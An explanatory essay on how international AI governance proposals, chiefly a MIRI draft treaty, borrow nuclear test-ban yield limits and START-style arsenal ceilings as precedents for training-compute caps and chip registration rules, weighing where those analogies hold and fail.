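# How AI governance proposals use nuclear test bans and arsenal ceilings as precedents

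## The nuclear agreements and the AI limits compared with them

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers the laws, standards and agreements that guide how companies and states develop AI. Most of it is national, but some researchers also want governments to agree with one another to keep AI development below a fixed limit. Since about 2022, people proposing such limits have cited past nuclear arms control agreements as precedents to show that a new agreement is possible, well designed or likely to work.

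*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) sorts the nuclear treaties into three groups. Test bans forbid all nuclear explosions or only those of a certain kind or size. Arms limitation treaties set arsenal ceilings, which cap the number of weapons, or of the missiles and aircraft that carry them, that a state may hold or deploy. Under nonproliferation treaties, most states forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection of their civilian nuclear industry. AI proposals borrow institutions and inspection rules from the nonproliferation treaties, but their precedents for numerical limits are mainly test bans and arsenal ceilings.

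### Test bans

The first test ban grew out of alarm over radioactive fallout. In March 1954 the United States set off an experimental hydrogen device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, expecting the equivalent of eight million tons of TNT. It yielded nearly twice that, and the fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the U.S. Department of State's history of the agreement, describes eight years of effort to reach it. The effort kept stalling because Western governments would not sign without a way to detect secret tests, and instruments of the time could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

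The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union got round this in 1963 by leaving out most underground tests. Their Partial Test Ban Treaty (also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty) forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. France and China never signed it. The treaty does not limit the size or number of the explosions it allows.

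The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 3 July 1974, introduced a limit on the size of nuclear tests. It prohibits tests above 150 kilotons, a force equal to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Arms Control Association says this meant neither side could any longer test new or existing weapons beyond the "fractional-megaton" range. According to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House document from 1976, each country had conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade.

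For about fourteen years, the treaty's 150-kiloton limit rested on two declarations of intent. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but in 1976 each announced separately that it would observe the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A companion treaty of that year applied the same limit to any single explosion for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, after negotiators had agreed on stronger rules for checking compliance.

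The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a briefing for the US Congress, calls a ban on all nuclear tests the oldest item on the nuclear arms control agenda. The United Nations General Assembly adopted such a treaty in 1996. It would forbid nuclear explosions of any size in any environment, but it has never entered into force. The organisation preparing for its entry into force counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, whose Senate voted it down in October 1999. Even so, North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

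### Arsenal ceilings

The agreements on numbers involved only the United States and the Soviet Union. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in 1969 and in 1972 produced an interim agreement, SALT I, and a separate treaty restricting missile defences. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, summarise SALT I as a freeze. Neither side could build new launchers for intercontinental missiles, and either could add submarine launchers only to replace older ones. The agreement limited the number of launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads.

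The two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. It required each side to reduce its arsenal to at most 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles, meaning intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. START II followed in 1993 but never entered into force, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. New START, in force from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, lowered the ceilings to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles. Warheads in storage did not count toward the limits in START I or New START.

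### Training caps and chip limits

Developers train a modern AI model on large numbers of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on the training data. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so people who want to limit capability have looked for ways to limit computation.

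A training cap limits the total computation used in one training run, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The most detailed draft treaty with a training cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute argues that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It sets a tighter cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already exist when the agreement starts.

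Even a unit this simple needs a counting rule, because chips can work in shorter number formats that are faster but less precise, and a developer might argue that a short operation should count for less than a full one. The draft rules this out by counting either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also defines "training run" broadly enough to include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts.

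Chip limits instead restrict how many AI chips an actor may make, hold or connect, or where the actor may keep them. Because chips differ in speed, proposals convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Scher and colleagues put that speed at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format. Under their draft, any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that its government has declared to an international body and opened to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if fast enough cables join them, or if they work together on a task. The draft does not cap how many chips a country may own.

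A training run, like a nuclear test, is a discrete event whose size can be expressed as one number, and a cap on that size applies to each event separately. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not limit the number of tests, so a country could conduct several at 149 kilotons without breaching it. A training cap likewise lets a developer do any number of runs below the cap. The two differ most in duration, since an explosion is over in an instant while a large training run lasts for weeks or months, long enough for someone to notice and stop it.

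Chips are more like missiles because they still exist when not in use. An inspector can count them on any given day, and an owner can move, hide or scrap them. A limit on such a stock must start with an inventory and a definition of what counts as one item. START I needed both, as does any rule measured in H100-equivalents.

The limit on unmonitored chips is there to make a secret breach of the training cap impractically slow. The computation in a training run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues work this through for the largest cluster their draft would leave unmonitored, which is sixteen H100s. Using an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles their speed, and running at 50 percent of peak, these chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in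 7.3 days and the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in two years. A hundred times as many chips at the same efficiency would reach the prohibited level in about a week.

Negotiators could limit the size of nuclear tests and the size of arsenals in separate treaties decades apart, because many warheads do not add up to one larger test. An AI agreement has to take each of its two limits into account when setting the other.

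### What a cited precedent can show

Someone who cites a nuclear treaty in support of an AI limit may be making any of three claims.

- **States can agree to such a rule.** MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of the institute's draft agreement, points to the nuclear nonproliferation agreements as evidence that the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem".
- **This is how to write it.** Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit as an example of a number that heads off later disputes over vague wording.
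- **The rule will achieve its aim.** An advocate makes this claim by arguing that the 150-kiloton limit held back the largest warheads and that a training cap would therefore hold back the most dangerous models.

These claims need very different amounts of evidence. A signed treaty between rivals is strong evidence that rivals can sign one, although their motives matter. In 1963 all three governments faced a public frightened of fallout. Even a failed treaty can guide drafting, because its definitions and procedures can still be copied. Showing that a treaty was effective is much harder, because that requires some idea of what states would have done without it, which the treaty text doesn't contain.

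A treaty's legal status is also a poor guide to whether states will keep to its limits. The United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit long before it was legally binding, and nuclear testing has almost stopped even though the comprehensive ban is still not in force. Scharre and Lamberth surveyed attempts at arms control since antiquity, counting as successes only those that restrained what states did. They concluded that legal status had little or no bearing on success, and that fear of the other side responding in kind mattered far more. The dates of nuclear tests alone can't show whether there have been so few since 2000 because of the norm against testing or because the established nuclear powers had already learned most of what they needed from earlier tests.

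Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and they rest the case for effectiveness on arguments specific to AI. That rule is sensible but hard to keep. In their commentary on the training cap, they say that the purpose and effect of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was to hinder, at least somewhat, the development of larger warheads, and then draw a parallel with larger training runs. By mentioning the treaty's effect, they make a claim about its results as well as citing it as an example of drafting.

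### How the comparison entered AI policy

The early literature did not focus mainly on training caps or chip counts. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, asked whether states could restrain their armed forces' use of AI, and drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. First, norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. Second, organised communities of experts can initiate arms control. Third, complex military systems have accidents even when everyone means well, so promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI may be less reliable than they seem. These lessons concern politics and organisations, and none depends on finding a unit of measurement for AI comparable to the kiloton.

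*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that covered nuclear weapons and the science, materials and technology behind them. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, and by the end of the year the talks had collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure overdetermined, because mistrust, conflicting interests and incompatible expectations all worked against an agreement. They were interested in how far the idea got, since a scheme that would normally have looked naive became official American policy. Hard-headed officials supported it as well as idealists, though some of that support was cynical and much of it did not last.

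Because a single shock could have changed the outcome of this one episode, they also advise readers to study how officials formed beliefs and made choices, and not to treat the result as the main evidence. They list ways in which AI differs from the nuclear case, and two of these bear directly on the later proposals. Outsiders can observe nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than AI development. And the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, while nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI. The second difference complicates applying arsenal ceilings to chips. A state with enough warheads to retaliate gives up little by accepting a ceiling, but it is unclear what number of chips, if any, a state would consider enough.

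Rivals can observe little about each other's software, so Scharre and Lamberth considered what states could check instead. One of their four options was to restrict computing infrastructure. States might control specialised AI chips through a nonproliferation arrangement, or restrict very large computing facilities if others could observe or track them. This option depended on only a few producers continuing to make the chips, which Scharre and Lamberth thought uncertain. They also noted that more efficient methods might reduce the computing needed.

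However, AI seemed to them a general-purpose technology like the internal combustion engine. They thought the closest historical analogy was the attempt to control the new weapons of the industrial age, from 1868 to the eve of the Second World War, rather than nuclear arms control. They observed that the Cold War agreements on weapon numbers had complicated rules but needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. For technologies still taking shape, they expected rules about a weapon's intended purpose to last longer than rules about technical details. A cap written in FLOP is a rule about a technical detail. But they also found that one arms control agreement tends to raise the odds of the next, which gives some support to starting with a modest limit.

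In 2023 Baker narrowed the comparison to training on industrial quantities of specialised chips, and asked whether states could check compliance as they had with nuclear treaties. By late 2025 Scher and colleagues had listed precedents for individual articles of a draft treaty. For the training cap, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, START I and a 1922 naval treaty as examples of limits set below what the parties already had. For the rule on chips, they cite START I's exchange of data on where each side kept its weapons.

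## Training caps and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Article IV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the fullest attempt to base a training cap on nuclear precedent. Each article of the draft has a commentary and a separate note on which treaties support it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, is the nuclear treaty closest to a training cap.

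### What Article IV requires

The cap of 10^24 FLOP binds each government and everyone in its jurisdiction. It is far below the largest training runs, which have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the cap would cost about a million dollars.

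The tighter cap of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which is the training done after a model has learned general patterns from a very large dataset. It also covers any new training of a model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall the released models, but they can forbid large modifications to them.

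Before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts, the government must send the training code and an estimate of the total computation to the Coalition Technical Body, which the draft would create, and give that agency's staff supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or ask for changes. During the run, the agency can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. An earlier version, the *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It, was more lenient because a central agency made the decision, and a run counted as approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days.

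The agency can exempt training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exempted runs may exceed the cap under supervision.

The 1974 treaty had nothing like this approval process. Below 150 kilotons, neither country needed the other's permission to test.

### A numerical limit set below current practice

Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's 150-kiloton limit to support setting a numerical cap on training. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. They use computation as a substitute because developers can estimate it in advance and inspectors could check it by monitoring the chips.

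The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's yield limit settled arguments about wording, but disputes over compliance continued. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accused the Soviet Union of violating the limit, when estimates of a test's yield could be wrong by a factor of two. MIRI concedes that the rules for counting FLOP also need more work.

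The way governments arrived at 150 kilotons is less encouraging, because the limit was a bargain between weapons programmes and diplomacy. Ernest Graves, a US Army general involved in the American preparations, recalls in the US Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves* that he and his colleagues did not want the treaty to restrict the United States without a tangible benefit. He says their efforts made the limit three times as high as originally proposed.

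A bargain of that kind did limited harm in 1974, because nothing special happens at 150 kilotons. But a training cap has to lie below the point where models become dangerous, and nobody knows where that is. MIRI openly calls its cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. If negotiators tripled the training cap to satisfy their own industries, they might use up the safety margin without knowing it.

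Scher and colleagues defend a cap below developers' current training levels by citing treaties in which powerful states agreed to give up weapons they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, a measure of their size, and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

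The precedents that reduced weapons stocks are slightly off the point as support for a training cap, though, because Article IV would let people go on using every existing model, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The article forbids new training runs of a size that developers have already carried out. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a better precedent for that, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the decade before they signed it. Scher and colleagues do not use the treaty for this purpose, and their case would be stronger if they did.

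The Threshold Test Ban Treaty also suggests that delaying a cap after signature can encourage a rush to act before it applies. The treaty's limit was to apply from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing, and Graves recalls seeing a need for an accelerated programme of high-yield tests before then. AI developers would have the same incentive to hurry between signature and entry into force, and arguably a stronger one, since the draft would let them keep using whatever they had finished by then.

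### Larger warheads after 1974

Scher and colleagues claim that the 1974 treaty "at least somewhat" hindered larger warheads, which is close to the standard account. FAS describes the limit as militarily important and credits it with reducing the explosive force of new warheads that the two countries could otherwise have tested. That is true in one sense, because after 1976 neither country could test a new one-megaton design at full power, and military planners don't like to depend on an untested weapon.

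It is harder to show that the treaty changed the weapons the two countries went on to build, because warheads might well have shrunk without it. The race towards ever larger explosions was over well before 1974. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) puts the largest explosion in history, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba of 1961, at 50 megatons, more than 300 times the later limit. By the 1970s missiles were becoming more accurate, and a more accurate missile needs a smaller explosion to destroy the same target. Graves explains that planners worked out the yield they needed from the type of target and the accuracy of the missile. They hoped further testing would give them the same yield at perhaps half the weight, which would allow a smaller and cheaper missile.

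Large warheads did not disappear either. The Bulletin gives the yield of the B83 bomb, the largest American weapon still deployed in 2021, as 1.2 megatons, eight times the treaty's test limit. The B83 entered service in 1983, when both countries had been observing the limit for seven years. This was possible because the treaty restricted tests, not weapons. In a thermonuclear weapon, a first-stage fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion explosion. Designers can test the first stage, or the whole device at reduced power, and calculate the rest from earlier full-scale results.

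Contemporaries disagreed about how much the limit mattered. According to the Heritage Foundation's paper, supporters of arms control thought 150 kilotons was much too high to restrain anyone, while sceptics of the treaty thought it had frozen a Soviet lead in high-yield warheads. The sceptics' complaint better supports Scher and colleagues' argument, because a limit can freeze a lead only if it stops the other side from catching up.

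People who wanted to slow weapons development in the 1980s looked for a threshold much lower than 150 kilotons. *Low Threshold Test Ban* (1987), an article in *International Security*, cites several then-recent works on the idea, most of them about verification. FAS, writing during the Reagan administration, also warned that a threshold of, say, one kiloton would create considerable pressure to test just below it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium* (2025) credits the norm against all nuclear testing with impeding new and more advanced warhead designs. Because that claim is about having no tests at all, it does not carry over to a limit as high as 150 kilotons.

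So "at least somewhat" is fair, but it is weak support for a cap on AI training. A treaty that made large warheads a little harder to develop could count as a modest success, since one more large warhead changed little when thousands already existed. Scher and colleagues hold their own agreement to a stricter standard, writing that a breakout to superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once". Partial restraint under the test ban treaty doesn't show that a numerical cap can meet that standard.

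### Kilotons and FLOP

A kiloton is a unit of energy, so a 150-kiloton explosion would release the same energy today as it did in 1974, and energy largely determines how destructive a nuclear explosion is. Yield was an imperfect measure of military value, since greater accuracy could make up for a lower yield. But no laboratory discovery could make a 150-kiloton explosion as powerful as a one-megaton explosion.

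FLOP measure the computation used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a cap that stays at 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models every year. A limit on warhead weight would have been a closer nuclear equivalent. Graves's designers hoped to get the same yield from half the weight, and under a weight limit they could have used that skill to double the yield instead.

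The performance that a given number of FLOP can achieve is growing at an uncertain rate, and estimates of that rate have been rising. The draft agreement uses a figure of about threefold a year, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that this study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). The 2024 study looked only at pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

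In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher later examined models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. For each level of ability, Scher found the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each line. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

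In its newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It also warns against relying heavily on any of these numbers, because developers often do not disclose how much computation they used, tests of ability go out of date within a few years, and many of the trend lines are based on a handful of models.

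The monitoring threshold is a hundredth of the cap, and the cap is about a hundredth of the largest known runs. Once efficiency improves a hundredfold, a legal run at the cap could therefore match a 10^26 FLOP run today, and a run that needs no approval could match a run at the cap today.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation for the same ability | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, from the 2024 study | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
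| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2-fold to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI, models of 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

These times assume that progress continues at the same rate, and they do not show when a capped run could produce superintelligence, because nobody knows how much computation that takes. Even so, they are short for an agreement meant to last for decades if necessary. After two years of progress at Epoch AI's rate, a developer could use 16 H100 chips for about a week, without telling anyone, and get a model as good as the best that the agreement allowed at the start.

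A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs in small experiments and attributed most of the improvement to a few changes that help much more in large runs than in small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might amount to only 20-fold, against the 22,000-fold that the 2024 study implies. If so, part of what looks like steady invention came from developers scaling up, and a cap would remove that part. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about 10^23 FLOP, which is still below the cap, are an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

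Data may matter more than algorithms. Epoch AI thinks that much of the recent gain comes from better training data, including text written by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computation. Existing large models stay in use under Article IV, so developers could distill from them unless the rules on technique forbade it.

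A training cap is in one respect a stronger tool than a limit on nuclear tests, because nobody can build a large model without training it, whereas a country could build a large warhead without testing it at full power, as the B83 shows. But violations of a training cap are harder to reverse, since a training run over the limit leaves a working model, while a nuclear test over the limit gives its designers some measurements. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) notes that the largest openly released models fit into about a terabyte, and argues that no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

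### Adjustable thresholds and restricted research

Scher and colleagues know that a fixed cap would weaken over time. They set the starting figure low partly to leave room for improvements made before the agreement takes effect, and their draft lets the agency change the figure later. If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it by consensus.

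The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is no precedent for repeatedly lowering a training cap, because its limit has stayed at 150 kilotons since 1974. A training cap has to fall every year or two just to stay equally strict, and both powers must agree to each cut. If they disagree, the old cap stays in place and becomes slightly looser in effect each month. In arms control, a deadlock usually leaves a limit as strict as it was.

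Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce, because more people can afford the computation needed to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that, as this amount of computation shrinks, finding hidden facilities is the first verification task to become unmanageable. MIRI accepts the trade-off, noting that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run much more easily than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run.

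The main answer is therefore to stop the improvements. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on more efficient chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Article IV extends the restrictions to training itself through a list of approved techniques. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar algorithm in the code for a monitored run has evidence of forbidden research. The agency could also use the monitored runs to see how much progress was still occurring despite the restrictions, and adjust the thresholds accordingly.

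If these restrictions held, the same number of FLOP would produce roughly the same capability from year to year, and the comparison with the kiloton would be much better. The 1974 treaty had no such rule and didn't need one, because its limit on explosions stayed just as strict whatever weapons laboratories studied. The cap in the AI agreement needs the research ban to stay as strict over time.

It also relies on different precedents. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, created it. They note that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Neither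 precedent is close to a worldwide ban on improving a commercial technology. The secrecy law kept knowledge from spreading but was not meant to stop American laboratories from improving their own weapons, and Asilomar stopped some experiments with the consent of the people who wanted to do them.

Barnett, a co-author of the draft, considers the research ban necessary but fragile. To restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would probably need some restrictions on research. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not open their classified programmes to foreign inspectors. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers will achieve far less. Barnett also considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can erase knowledge of a better method. If that progress went on long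 enough, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on computation would then probably be unworkable.

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a cap on training computation will not by itself pause AI development, even if it is set below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues would agree, which is why their draft includes a research ban in Article VIII. Anyone who borrows their training cap and cites the 150-kiloton limit as precedent, but leaves out the research ban, is relying on a measure that will not work alone.

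### Other proposals for a training cap

Few other proposals for a training cap use test bans as precedents. The most common nuclear model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), even when a proposal's central rule is a numerical limit.

Finke lists a proposal that Miotti and Wasil published in 2023, two years before the MIRI draft. It would have prohibited AI systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, the same figure that Scher and colleagues later chose, and regulated those above 10^21 FLOP. The treaty text borrows heavily from the NPT, though it names no earlier arms control agreement. Its preamble refers to the consequences that "would be visited upon all humankind", which closely follows the NPT's opening. The text commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race, as the NPT does for nuclear weapons. It would also let a state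 withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition taken from the NPT.

The text also describes its thresholds as imperfect proxies and notes that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. It provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, and for an international agency to adjust both thresholds. Annual reviews would be barely frequent enough if efficiency improved threefold each year. At the rates in Scher's later analysis, the cap could become largely ineffective between conferences.

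*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of chip controls that would let governments halt large training runs. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as a typical initial ceiling. According to its summary, the proposal was inspired by the NPT and its inspectorate, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. These arrangements control who can obtain a technology and check what people do with it, but none of them limits the size of anything. They suit a plan that consists mostly of chip registries, licences and hardware locks.

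Al Ramiah and colleagues look outside arms control for ways to keep the threshold up to date. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission revise its FLOP thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. They also suggest that regulators give models a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than before. This rule addresses changes in how much ability a given number of FLOPs produces more directly than any nuclear treaty could. Because it depends on tests that measure ability well, and current tests do not, Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep a substantial safety margin.

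The proposals disagree on where to set the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans for international AI agreements, and the training caps in them are 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The highest cap would permit larger runs than most that developers have carried out so far, so it would slow future growth, whereas the MIRI figure would force developers to return to smaller runs. Arms reductions are relevant precedents only for caps that require such a return.

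Finke's paper assumes a training cap like the one in the MIRI draft and discusses how such an agreement should end. Finke surveys earlier treaties, including START I, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and agreements on biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None is a test ban, and none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty would have been a useful precedent, because it runs for five-year terms and renews automatically unless one side gives notice.

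## Chip limits and the counting of arsenals

Inspectors can enforce a training cap only if they can find and monitor the chips. Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore requires governments to locate, list and gather their AI chips. The article's precedents are mostly treaties on weapons stockpiles, above all START I.

### Declaration and consolidation under Article V

Article V covers any cluster of chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run across many small sites. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, and three in the same building exceed it.

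Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each government must find every such cluster, move it to a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where they exist. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Before anyone moves chips, the government must give 14 days' notice and wait for the agency's approval. Broken chips count as working chips until the agency certifies their destruction.

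Many data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, in private hands, once they had monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger facilities, and their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If there were still too many sites to monitor, the agency could demand further consolidation.

| Duty under Article V | Precedent that Scher and colleagues cite |
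|---|---|
| List the chips and where they are | Washington Naval Treaty: inventories of large warships and their tonnage. START I: a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams |
| Keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible | START I: no intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites |
| Do not hide clusters or split them up | SALT I, START I and others: no interference with the other side's satellites and remote sensors |
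| Accept inspectors, and destroy chips only under supervision | START I's on-site inspections. Chemical Weapons Convention: 97 declared production facilities, most of them since verifiably destroyed |

Declaration has good precedents. In 1922 and again in 1991, rival powers exchanged lists of their most important weapons, and the 1991 lists included locations. Baker explains why such lists are useful even when a government lies. If Russia reports the number of missiles at each base, a visit to a single base can prove the report false, whereas the other side would need to know about many bases to disprove a national total. A chip register organised by site could likewise be proved false by a visit to one site.

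Consolidation has weaker support. The START I rule about space-launch sites separated two kinds of rocket that are easy to confuse, which makes it a reasonable precedent for separating AI chips from other computers, but it did not require anyone to gather missiles into fewer places. Baker describes closer precedents that Scher and colleagues could have used. Some missile treaties allowed certain equipment only in certain locations, and some limited the number and size of particular kinds of facility, which reduced the number of inspections needed.

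Chip limits also differ from arsenal ceilings in purpose. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a few known places partly so that other countries could disable them if a government broke the agreement. A nuclear power needs some of its weapons to survive an attack, so it is very unlikely to agree to gather them where its rival could destroy them all. Article V would require governments to accept that kind of exposure for their chips, and no arsenal treaty shows that they would agree to it.

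The two superpowers also owned their missiles, whereas companies own most AI chips. To address this problem, the draft cites precedents from outside nuclear arms control. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make private firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended its Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues add that the US government could, if necessary, take chips for public use and compensate the owners.

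### Why sixteen chips

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes from arithmetic rather than from any treaty. The computation in a training run is the number of chips × the speed of each × utilisation × time, where utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves. If a rule limits the number of unmonitored chips, a larger secret run has to take longer, and 16 H100s would need two years to reach the training cap.

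Scher and colleagues repeat the calculation for other sizes of cluster and set out a timetable for registering each.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When governments should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
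| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The deadlines closely match the computing times, so if someone started a forbidden run on the day the agreement took effect, inspectors would be due at about the time it finished or a little before. The very largest data centres are an exception because they could reach the cap within hours. For those, the plan relies on sending inspectors immediately and on governments having tracked the sites beforehand.

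However, the timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while the timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Two years looks more realistic. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough to build more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips each.

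The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a nuclear precedent for starting with whatever is easiest to detect, because it left out underground tests. But that exception lasted for decades, during which the nuclear powers did most of their testing underground. A two-year gap for small clusters would matter less if it closed on time.

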